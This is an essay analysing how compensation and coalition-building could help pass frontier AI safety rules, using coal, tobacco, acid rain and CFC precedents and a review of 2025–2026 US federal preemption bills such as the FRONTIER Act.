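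A government should be less likely to break a compensation deal over AI audits than one over the closure of an industry. A developer that submits to audits keeps its revenue and its lobbyists, so it can punish a government that breaks the deal. A miners' union is less able to do this because it has few members left once the pits have closed. A permanent ban on training larger models would put developers in a position more like the miners'.

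Payment can also encourage the activity it is meant to end. Under a United Nations carbon market, factories that made a refrigerant could earn credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the process produces as waste. Michael Wara estimated in *Is the global carbon market working?* (2007) that the credits would be worth about €4.7 billion, although destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) found in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* that Russian plants under a related scheme raised their output of waste gas to unprecedented levels once they could earn more credits by producing more of it.

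If a government paid companies to cancel dangerous training runs, start-ups would have a reason to announce such runs to get the payment. The government could limit this by paying only for activity before a fixed past date, but a company that expected another buyout would still have a reason to increase its future claim.

Many people also think such payments are unfair. Under the polluter-pays principle, a company that creates a danger should pay to remove it, but compensation makes the people who faced the danger pay the company to stop. In *Dealing with Losers* (2014), the legal scholar Michael Trebilcock replies that people often invest based on existing policy, sometimes because the government encouraged them to. He adds that losers who get nothing may block a reform that would help society as a whole. Refusing to compensate them may therefore let the harm continue. Trebilcock also counts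 slower timetables and exemptions for existing activity as ways to soften the loss without paying cash.

Trebilcock's point about reliance is more persuasive for a farmer with a government quota than for a frontier AI developer. AI companies have invested while legislatures were debating limits, and some of their executives have asked for rules. His practical argument for compensation doesn't depend on whether the losers deserve it, but it works only if the reform would fail without the payment. If the reform would pass anyway, the payment is unnecessary, but companies still have a strong incentive to claim that it is needed.

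### Permits, buyouts and coal closures

The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 compensated power companies with emission allowances instead of cash. The law set up an acid rain programme that eventually capped sulphur dioxide from power stations at about 8.95 million tons a year. A company needed an allowance for each ton it emitted, and could buy or sell allowances. The government gave nearly all of them to existing power stations for free. At the 1999 price of about $150 each, a year's allowances were worth roughly $1.3 billion.

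Giving the allowances away did not weaken the cap. Suppose allowances cost $150 a ton, and a power station emits 100,000 tons a year and can cut 40,000 of them at an average cost of $100 a ton. If it had to buy every allowance, it would spend $4 million on the cuts and $9 million on allowances for the remaining 60,000 tons, or $13 million in total. With 50,000 free allowances, it has to buy only 10,000, and its total cost falls to $5.5 million. It makes the same cuts in both cases, because each ton it doesn't emit saves it a $150 allowance.

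Joskow and Schmalensee (1998), in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*, compared the allowances Congress gave each recipient with what it would have received under simple benchmark rules. They found plenty of special pleading, and power stations in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio received an extra 200,000 allowances a year in the programme's first phase. But the overall pattern was more complicated than simple theories of interest-group power would predict. In the second phase the total was fixed, so extra allowances for one company left fewer for the others, which gave them a reason to object.

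Miners of high-sulphur coal got much less. The Senate rejected, by one vote, an amendment from Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia to support miners who lost their jobs, and the final law authorised only $250 million over five years for displaced workers. The allowances were worth far more, but they were probably easier to give away because they did not appear in the budget as spending.

The 2004 tobacco buyout compensated quota owners and growers in cash. Since the 1930s the US government had kept tobacco prices high by limiting how much each farm could sell. The Fair and Equitable Tobacco Reform Act ended these quotas and paid $7 to the owner and $3 to the grower for each pound of quota, based on 2002 levels, over ten years. Congress charged the nearly $10 billion in payments to cigarette makers and other tobacco companies, which benefited from cheaper leaf once the quotas ended.

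In July 2004 the Senate tied the buyout for tobacco farmers to a bill that would let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. House negotiators kept the buyout and dropped the regulation, which did not become law until 2009. Once the buyout passed, supporters of regulation could no longer use it to win over tobacco-state legislators. A sponsor who offers compensation in return for a burden has to keep both in the same bill until the final vote.

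Germany's coal law of 2020 shows how hard it is to set the right amount of compensation. It requires the country's coal power stations to close by 2038. The government agreed to pay €2.6 billion to RWE and €1.75 billion to LEAG, two operators that burn lignite, a soft brown coal. It also promised the mining regions up to €40 billion. The European Commission, which polices state subsidies, opened an investigation in 2021 because it doubted that Germany should compensate the operators for profits lost so far in the future.

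The dispute was about what the plants would have earned without the law. Suppose a plant makes €100 million a year and has to close ten years early. The operator will claim €1 billion. If rising carbon prices would have made the plant unprofitable after three years, the real loss is €300 million. The operator knows much more than the government about the plant's future profits, and has a reason to estimate them high.

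In 2022 RWE agreed to stop burning coal in 2030, eight years early, without extra payment. This suggests it no longer expected to earn much from coal in those eight years, though the deal also let two units run longer during the gas crisis. The Commission approved RWE's €2.6 billion in compensation in December 2023 after concluding that the amount was proportionate.

For hard-coal plants, Germany held auctions in which operators bid the sum they would accept to close. The first round, in 2020, retired about 4,800 megawatts for €317 million. Competition brought the price down to roughly €66,000 a megawatt, well below the maximum of €165,000. An auction among five AI developers would have far fewer bidders, and each would know how badly the government needed it to take part.

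### Whether compensation changes votes

The best causal evidence that compensation reduces political resistance comes from Spain. In October 2018 its Socialist government signed an agreement with unions and mining companies to close most of the remaining coal mines by the end of the year. The agreement provided early retirement for older miners, retraining, and €250 million of investment in mining areas over about a decade. Around 1,000 miners and contractors stood to lose their jobs, so the investment came to roughly €250,000 per job, though much of it was for local businesses and land restoration.

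Bolet, Green and González-Eguino measured the electoral effect in *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy*, using a difference-in-differences design that compared coal-mining municipalities with similar ones without mines. At the 2019 election, the Socialist share of the vote rose by about two percentage points more in the coal areas. They argue that the agreement was more acceptable partly because unions helped negotiate it.

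The comparison is valid only if the two groups of municipalities would otherwise have followed the same trend. It also measures the combined effect of the closures and the compensation, so it cannot show the effect of the closures alone. European rules already required uncompetitive mines to close or repay their subsidies by the end of 2018. Some voters may therefore have credited the government with softening a loss they expected anyway. An AI company facing a new state law would be less likely to see the burden as inevitable.

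Compensation also needs support from the people who pay for it. *Creating Climate Coalitions* (Gaikwad, Genovese and Tingley, 2022) used survey experiments to test which features of climate policies appealed to the general public and to residents of coal regions in the United States and India. Residents of coal regions wanted compensation for lost jobs, while the wider public preferred general investment and payments spread across more people. Support for compensating vulnerable groups was still considerable in both countries.

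These results do not carry over to firms very well. A miner may care about staying in his town or about the government having negotiated with his union, and he gives up nothing by voting for it afterwards. A company's managers answer to shareholders, so they will accept money if it exceeds what they expect to gain by fighting, and they may then lobby for more. The evidence on firms comes mostly from cases such as acid rain, where nobody can observe how the companies would have behaved without the free allowances.

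The surveys are better evidence of whether the public would agree to pay. If voters prefer broad investment to helping miners in particular, they will probably be even less willing to compensate five of the richest companies in the world, though no survey described here tested that.

### Why cash works badly for AI

The sums that settled disputes over coal and tobacco are small compared with AI investment. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Germany agreed to pay its lignite operators €4.35 billion (roughly $5 billion) for closing down, about 1% of Stargate's planned spending. If investors expect a return of 10% a year, delaying the full $500 billion by three months would cost them about $12.5 billion, two and a half times the German payment.

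Cash remains practical for cheap duties. If an annual audit costs a developer $5 million, the government could pay for all five companies' audits for $25 million a year. It might even want to, because an auditor paid by the government has less reason to please the developer. But the government would struggle to pay for the duties that companies would spend heavily to block, such as a long halt to training.

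Legal relief is therefore a more useful offer. It costs the Treasury nothing directly, and its value to a company rises with the cost of the laws it avoids. The burden falls instead on other people, including residents who would lose the protection of their state's laws and, if the relief covers lawsuits, future victims.

### Preemption as payment

Most of the bargaining has been over preemption. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Future of Privacy Forum explains in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that restricted AI models or automated decisions, while allowing laws that made AI easier to use. Alan Butler, a privacy advocate who opposed the plan, writes in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that states would have lost federal funding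 if they enforced the barred laws. Supporters tried a five-year compromise. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that removed the whole provision.

The moratorium offered developers years of relief but gave supporters of regulation no federal safety duties in return, so they had nothing to gain by agreeing to it. This probably wasn't the only reason it lost so badly, since many Republicans also objected to taking power from the states.

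In the next serious attempt in Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered an exchange. On 4 June 2026 they published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Obernolte's office, describes a three-year freeze on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI, and victims could still sue under common law.

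In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire federally licensed auditors. Violations would cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would also protect whistleblowers and authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The audit and transparency duties would expire after three years along with the freeze unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

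Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, as Hendrix reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The trade union federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen criticised the preemption clause. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not be a basis for productive dialogue.

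Safety groups objected less to the draft's duties than to the preemption of state laws offered in exchange. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the existing floor on state AI laws into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). His group had already begun advertising in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but did not think it justified overriding the states.

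The draft would also have taken authority, though not money, from state legislators, making them political losers in Acemoglu and Robinson's terms. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a letter against the freeze from 203 legislators in 42 states, including Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who had sponsored HB 286. The sponsors offered to let state attorneys general receive reports and enforce the federal rules. This would have returned some authority to state officials, but it did little for legislators who wanted to write their own rules.

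### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced a revised version of the safety provisions, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a press release from Obernolte's office, both sponsors described the bill as exchanging stronger oversight for one national standard.

The preemption is narrower than in June. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, although a court might read "new" as exempting laws already in force. It gives no expiry date. If there is none, states would face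 a narrower preemption that lasts until Congress repeals it, instead of a broad one that lasts three years.

Supporters of regulation would also get more than any state has enacted. Developers would have to report unauthorised access to model weights even if nobody was hurt. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would need a licensed verification organisation to assess them continuously. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days provisionally or 90 days by final order, with fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation. This power would revive part of the release bans that the governors of New York and California kept out of law.

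The emergency power also gives developers some relief. A developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order, and no other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds. A company worried about improvised government intervention might value that limit.

The narrower preemption won over some critics. Trahan's office collected their reactions in *What They're Saying*, where Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the bill the best on AI safety introduced anywhere. This is a sponsor's press release, so it leaves out people who remained opposed. Even one organization it quotes, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The wait could be long, since the bill text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) allows 180 days to write rules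 for licensing verifiers and gives the largest developers up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier.

The bargain changed again after the November elections, in which Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. On 19 November Trahan published a new summary with floor preemption, under which the federal law would override only weaker state laws. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). According to a Politico report cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

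| Version | What developers would get | What supporters of regulation would get | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Ten years, later five, free of most state AI laws | No federal safety duties | Senate removed it 99–1 |
| Discussion draft, June 2026 | Three years free of state laws on model development | Published frameworks, licensed auditors, whistleblower protection | Sponsors split it into separate bills |
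| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reporting | Frameworks, audits, wider incident reporting, emergency orders | No floor vote |
| Reworked version, November 2026 | Relief only from weaker state laws | The federal duties, further reporting and any stricter state laws | Full text unpublished; Obernolte not signed on |

Preemption is worth most to a developer that fears future state laws. Suppose a company sees a 2% chance each year that some state will let auditors hold back a new model for three months, at a cost of $1.6 billion. The expected loss over ten years is about $320 million, so permanent preemption of such laws would be worth that much to the company, compared with $50 million for ten years of audits. A three-year freeze on such laws would be worth about $96 million, or less if states passed the law as soon as the freeze ended. Floor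 preemption would not remove the risk, because such a law would be stricter than the federal one and would remain in force.

Even the July version might not protect the company from its worst case, a plain state ban on releasing dangerous models. Such a ban is arguably not a rule about transparency, audits or incident reporting, so a court could allow it.

A floor would still spare developers some duplicate paperwork, and some states might not bother to legislate once Congress had acted. But a company that meets the strictest state law usually meets the weaker ones already, so removing those would save it little. Deciding which law is stricter could also be difficult. The June draft gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, while New York allows only 72 hours. But the draft was stricter about stolen weights, which developers would have had to report even if no harm resulted, whereas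 New York requires a report only if somebody dies or is injured. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists who would decide as an unsettled question.

The main industry estimate of preemption's value does not establish how much developers would give up for it. In November 2025, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that Broadband Breakfast notes depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so a bill that displaced only the rules for a handful of frontier developers could deliver only a fraction of the benefit.

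The association does have a reasonable complaint about conflicting laws. Keith reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) that its president, Matt Schruers, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they could use to do it. A company can't obey two contradictory laws, however much it spends. Ordinary constitutional rules resolve conflicts between state and federal law, but not between the laws of two states. A national standard could help with conflicts between states even if it allowed stricter rules.

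Supporters of regulation also face Acemoglu and Robinson's problem. If Congress permanently displaced state laws, they would rely on later officials to keep the federal duties strong. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official use regulation to raise the coverage thresholds, which could exempt companies that the bill now covers, and the states could not fill the gap. The June draft dealt with this better because the duties and the freeze would have lapsed together, so neither side could have kept its half of the bargain after the other half expired. Even so, Fiefia told the panel that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" and thought the freeze was too long.

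Even with their new majorities, Democrats cannot pass the bill without Republican votes. They have 56 senators, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and President Trump can veto the bill. Democrats may think they no longer need to make developers a generous offer, but floor preemption would still need Republican votes and offers industry very little. Keith reports that neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year when they spoke at the panel on 1 December.

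### Safe harbours and public computing power

A safe harbour protects a firm from some legal liability if it meets a stated standard. For a developer that fears a $10 billion damages award, that protection could be worth far more than an audit costs. An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence against injury claims if an approved body had certified their models. But a company may do only what the standard requires, even when it knows of a danger that the standard does not cover.

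The FRONTIER Act would give legal protection to auditors instead of developers. A licensed verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless it caused death or serious injury by wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms would accept a $5 million fee for work that might expose them to a $10 billion claim. But carelessness would not count as wilful misconduct, so a verifier that missed an obvious danger would risk its licence and reputation but not a lawsuit from victims.

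A safe harbour can be combined with compensation for victims. In 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the vaccine business, Congress limited their liability and created a fund for people injured by vaccines. A small tax on each dose pays for it. This arrangement suits injuries that are rare and fairly predictable. A fund large enough for an AI catastrophe would be much harder to build, because the first claim could exceed everything the fund had collected.

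Public computing power is a weaker form of compensation, because it mostly goes to people other than those who pay for the measures. The June draft would have written the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource into law, to provide data and computing power to researchers, public bodies and small companies. This might persuade universities and start-ups to support the package, but it would not compensate a large developer that had to pay for audits.

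The sponsors then separated the computing power for universities from the audits. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split the draft into parts, as Saxena explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The House Science Committee approved 11 bills in July, while the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing in another committee in September. Splitting the draft meant fewer committees could stop any one part, but it also let universities get their computing power without helping to pass the audits, much as tobacco farmers had received their buyout without the regulation. Obernolte hoped to recombine the bills for a floor vote in December.

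## Building a coalition, including firms that gain from the rule

A university that wants public computing power will help pass an audit bill only if it cannot get the computing power without that bill. Other allies want the rule itself. The rule's beneficiaries are usually unorganised, so a sponsor does better to recruit groups formed for other purposes, such as unions or parents' groups, which already have members, staff and money. Some companies that would have to comply may also support the rule, since a rule rarely hurts all of them equally.

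Winning over a single company can matter a good deal. Suppose the five companies in the earlier example each spend $10 million against the audit bill, and that influence grows with the square root of spending, so that $10 million moves the bill's chance of passing by 10 percentage points and $40 million moves it by 20. (Meng and Rode found diminishing returns of this general kind in climate lobbying.) Together the five companies lower the bill's chance by about 22 points. If one of them switches sides and spends its $10 million supporting the bill, the other four still lower the chance by 20 points, but the fifth raises it by 10, so the net reduction is 10 points. Switching a fifth of the money therefore reverses more than half of the original effect. The company that switched can also testify that a company can comply and stay in business.

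### Bootleggers and Baptists

The American economist Bruce Yandle named this kind of alliance in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). When he reviewed proposed federal regulations for the Council on Wage and Price Stability in the 1970s, he was surprised to find that some companies were afraid he would get rid of costly rules. He argued that a rule can protect a company from competition while appearing to serve only the public. His example was the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support them because their legal competitors have to shut for the day.

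The Baptists and the bootleggers don't have to meet or agree about anything else. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers have money to offer. That reason has to suit whoever is in power. Drawing on her service in several US administrations, Dudley (2018) found in *Bootleggers & Baptists* that the moral arguments that succeed vary a great deal from one administration to the next.

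Such an alliance also affects which rule gets adopted. A bootlegger would much rather have a Sunday closing law than a larger police force, even if the police would do more to reduce drinking. A sponsor who allies with a company should therefore expect it to prefer the version of the rule that hurts its competitors most, and should check that this version also reduces the risk.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explained why a company might welcome a rule that costs it money. A company that tries to ruin its rivals by cutting prices loses money until they give up. If it can raise their costs instead, it may profit at once, and a compulsory product standard can raise them while costing a dominant company almost nothing. The strategy is profitable if the price the dominant company can charge rises by more than its own average cost does.

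Suppose two AI developers charge $10 for a unit of service, and a new law makes each of them pay $5 million a year for an audit.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold a year | 100 million | 2 million |
| Profit per unit before the audit | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Audit cost per unit | $0.05 | $2.50 |
| Profit per unit after the audit | $1.95 | −$0.50 |

The small developer closes. If the large one can then raise its price by 10 cents without losing customers, it takes in another $10 million a year and is $5 million better off after paying for its audit. If it can raise the price by only 3 cents, the law leaves it $2 million worse off.

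The large developer gains only because its rival closes. A fixed cost does not change the cost of serving one more customer, so a small developer that survived would have little reason to raise its price. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the older theory, including Salop and Scheffman's, mostly concerned costs that rise with output. A fixed cost instead helps a dominant company mainly by driving out competitors or discouraging new ones.

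An exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million would remove this gain. The small developer, with revenue of $20 million, would pay nothing and stay open, and the large one would lose $5 million. The burden would still be unequal among the covered companies, because a $5 million audit costs 0.8% of revenue for a developer that earns $600 million and less than 0.01% for one that earns $65 billion.

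### How DuPont came to support limits on CFCs

The best-known alliance between environmentalists and a regulated company produced the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. The American company DuPont was the largest producer, with nearly a quarter of world capacity in the mid-1970s.

In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a serious danger. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that the company meanwhile urged Congress to wait two or three years for better science, and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed 200,000 Americans.

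Consumer companies began to drop CFC aerosols, and the United States then banned most of them. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban, while their European competitors went on selling CFCs for aerosols. The ban also left American factories with too much capacity, which held prices down for over a decade. When the EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped set up a trade association to resist them. Then new studies predicted less damage to the ozone layer, and the Reagan administration lost interest in regulation. DuPont, which had spent about $70 million looking for substitutes in the late 1970s, stopped funding the search.

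In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. By the summer of 1986 EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85% cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Two DuPont scientists concluded that growing CFC production would significantly damage the ozone layer, and one of them came to believe strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. That September DuPont announced its support for international limits. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, writes that this announcement alone destroyed the industry's united front. France's Atochem opposed a treaty until the negotiations ended.

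The Montreal Protocol required only a 50% cut in CFCs by the late 1990s. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont said it would stop making CFCs altogether. Governments agreed on a full phase-out in London in 1990.

DuPont had a commercial reason to change sides. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins, but the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies knew how to make them. For example, a producer might sell 100,000 tonnes of CFCs at $1,000 a tonne and keep 2% as profit, or $2 million. If a ban cut its volume by 70%, but it sold the remaining 30,000 tonnes as a substitute at $6,000 a tonne and kept 15%, it would make $27 million. Its customers would hardly notice, because the maker of a refrigerator containing half a kilogram of the chemical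 would pay $3 instead of 50 cents. The rule therefore spread its cost among people who buy refrigerators, when it might have concentrated it on DuPont.

Maxwell and Briscoe call such an alliance "the green and the greedy". They say it was possible because some producers stood to gain more than others. Small producers, especially in developing countries, could not make the substitutes and lost their business.

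### What changed DuPont's mind

DuPont later testified to Congress that it made its 1988 decision because of the scientific panel's findings. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* argues instead that the company had always planned to control the market for replacements. Maxwell and Briscoe point to profit, science and the threat of American regulation. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* also stresses domestic law, crediting the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977 with committing the government to act on ozone before the science was certain.

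Strong evidence that CFCs caused the ozone hole arrived only after governments had signed the treaty, so it cannot explain why DuPont changed sides a year earlier, although the company's own modelling that summer may have contributed. That evidence explains the 1988 phase-out announcement much better. Profit alone does not explain the timing either. DuPont had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s but shelved them because customers would not pay more while CFCs were legal.

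By 1986 DuPont again expected American regulation. It had lost ground to European rivals over aerosols, so it had good reason to prefer a treaty that bound them too. The threat of domestic law therefore seems to best explain when DuPont acted, while the substitutes seem to best explain why it chose to lead. This is only a plausible reading, because there is only one such company to study.

Accounts also differ on how far along the substitutes were. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has written that American manufacturers had begun to switch before the treaty. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, thought the treaty made companies attempt what they had recently called impossible.

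Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, tested these claims by counting the patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 candidate substitutes and comparing them with counts for chemicals that had similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. After the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% relative to the comparison group and articles by 500%. A second statistical method gave smaller increases, of about 135% and 180%. Few patents mentioned the substitutes before 1987, and the number climbed gradually afterwards. Companies that had been hiding finished inventions would probably have filed a burst of patents as soon as the treaty was signed.

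Dugoua's evidence favours Benedick's account. Chemists had known about the candidate molecules for decades, but manufacturers still had to find out whether they were toxic and how to make them work in existing equipment. Patent counts cannot show how confident DuPont's managers were in private, and a company may back a rule because it expects to be the first to develop a substitute. A sponsor looking for such a company need not wait until the product is ready.

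DuPont did not get everything it had hoped for. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes, which also harmed the ozone layer, though much less than CFCs did. Electronics companies, which had bought the most profitable of DuPont's remaining CFCs, began cleaning circuit boards with water or redesigned their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. The public still got what it needed from the alliance, even though DuPont, its most powerful member, acted partly in its own interest. Within a decade of the treaty, production and consumption of CFCs had fallen by more than 80%.

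### Creating companies that gain

Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that the same would happen with climate policy, because its costs would fall heavily on a few industries. Governments can respond by helping to create companies that will gain from a later rule. In *Winning coalitions for climate policy*, Meckling and colleagues (2015) recommend supporting clean-energy industries before putting a price on carbon. Berkeley News' *How to beat the climate crisis* summarises their finding that coalitions for cutting emissions grow stronger as green industries form and expand. Many economists would start with the carbon price because it cuts emissions at the lowest cost, but one without organised supporters may never pass.

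California, for example, passed a law to limit greenhouse gases in 2006. In 2010 the oil refiners Valero and Tesoro were the largest funders of a ballot measure to suspend it. Investors in clean energy helped pay for the opposing campaign, and about 62% of voters rejected the measure. The vote does not prove that the clean-energy industry made the difference, because Californians who care about the climate may have been more likely both to support clean energy and to vote against the measure. Clean-energy companies also have an interest in keeping their subsidies after the need for them has passed.

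The closest equivalents in AI are the auditors, testing laboratories and security firms that check models. Illinois will give auditors customers from 2028, and California's SB 813 gives evaluators an official status they may want to protect. But if five developers each pay $5 million a year, the whole audit industry takes in $25 million, less than half of what Leading the Future spent on the 2026 elections. Auditors may help more by testifying that the work is feasible than by contributing money. They also have no reason to support a long halt to training, which would leave them with fewer models to audit.

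No company would obviously gain from a halt to frontier AI development as DuPont did from limits on CFCs, because no company sells a product that customers would have to buy in place of the next frontier model. The developer with the best current model comes closest, since its rivals would have to stop before they caught up.

### Which AI companies support which rules

Developers agree about regulation even less than chemical companies did, and some of them hold different positions in different places.

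| Company or group | Supported | Opposed or resisted | Possible private interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SB 53; SB 1047, hesitantly, after amendments | Earlier version of SB 1047 | Rules close to its existing practice |
| OpenAI | Illinois SB 315; a common standard for states; mandatory national rules | SB 1047 | One standard instead of many |
| Google | EU code of practice | SB 1047 | Predictable rules in large markets |
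| Meta | White House Accord | SB 1047; EU code of practice | Freedom to release models as it chooses |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Federal limits on state AI laws | SB 1047 | Value of the start-ups it owns shares in |
| Business Software Alliance, Information Technology Industry Council | June 2026 federal draft | — | Lower costs for members that operate in many states |

Industry positions have moved towards regulation, partly because blocking it has become harder. PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, describes lobbyists who have given up on preventing state laws and now ask for consistent ones. OpenAI calls its version "reverse federalism", in which the states settle on a common safety standard before the federal government does.

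Reuters reported on 9 September 2026 that OpenAI wanted mandatory national rules. Three days later Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. According to ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed about pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied the whole industry did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

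Self-interest could lead a company to ask for a limit on everyone while refusing to slow down alone. Suppose five developers each spend $20 billion on their next model, mostly because the others are doing so. If a law halved their spending, each would save $10 billion and probably keep its customers. A developer that halved its spending alone would save as much but might lose its customers to the other four. The developers may need the government to impose the limit, because a private agreement to slow down could break competition law, which generally forbids rivals to restrict output together.

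A law that slowed training might also benefit the public, if it gave researchers time to make models safer. But it suits a leading company better than one trying to catch up. That could explain Zuckerberg's reluctance, though he could just as easily be reluctant because he thinks the danger is smaller than Amodei does.

A company's demand for national rules is harder to interpret than its support for a particular bill. A company that calls for "mandatory national rules" may want them because they would be strict or because they would displace stricter state laws. A bill's sponsor can partly check a company's statements against political spending by the company and its executives. OpenAI has endorsed state safety laws, while its president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund a super PAC that wants light regulation. He gave the money personally, so it does not prove that the company was insincere,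 but a sponsor would be unwise to count on OpenAI's support for every bill.

People within a company can also disagree, as when OpenAI employees protested Brockman's donations. Skilled researchers are expensive to replace, so staff who support a rule may be able to influence their employer in ways an outside group cannot.

### Allies outside the industry

The groups with the most members mostly care about issues other than catastrophic risk. Child-safety groups want limits on chatbots that act as companions to teenagers, and they want companies to be liable when a child is harmed. Unions want protection for jobs and a say in how employers use AI. Opponents of data centres worry about electricity bills, water use and noise.

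Advocates of rules on catastrophic risk have reason to seek these allies, because the risk itself does little to motivate people to act. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British research group, reported a randomised trial in which 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI. Environmental harms scored 100 on the trial's index of willingness to act, and human extinction scored 14. The trial covered only Britain, and a harm that feels close to home will prompt more people to sign a petition. But the result is consistent with Wilson's and Melnick's accounts of how entrepreneurs rouse an inattentive public.

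Doug Fiefia's failed Utah bill, HB 286, covered both children's safety and frontier AI. PYMNTS reports that Fiefia then defeated an incumbent state senator whom Leading the Future had supported, and now plans to bring the bill back. One election is weak evidence of why people voted the way they did, but other legislators will have noticed that he won.

The allies' aims conflict in several places:

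- A developer can satisfy the opponents of a data centre by building it in another county, which does nothing to make the model safer.
- Construction unions want the jobs that data centres bring, so they may side with developers against the neighbours.
- Anthropic, the developer most willing to back safety laws, announced in November 2025 that it would spend $50 billion on American data centres. A campaign against such buildings would be a campaign against one of the coalition's main supporters.
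- An audit for catastrophic risk would not save a single clerical job, and a union may reasonably ask why it should spend money on one.

Opponents can use these differences. Supporters of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws tried to win over Senator Marsha Blackburn by exempting laws on child safety and on the use of performers' voices. She accepted a compromise, then withdrew her support because she thought the exemptions were too weak, and proposed the amendment that removed the whole moratorium. If the wording had satisfied her, the moratorium's other opponents would have lost a prominent Republican, and the exemptions would not have protected state laws on frontier developers.

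These groups unite against preemption because each has state laws to defend. The 2025 moratorium threatened nearly all of those laws, which made it easy to assemble a coalition against it. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would displace only some rules for frontier developers, so a children's group or a union would lose little if it passed and would have less reason to help either side.

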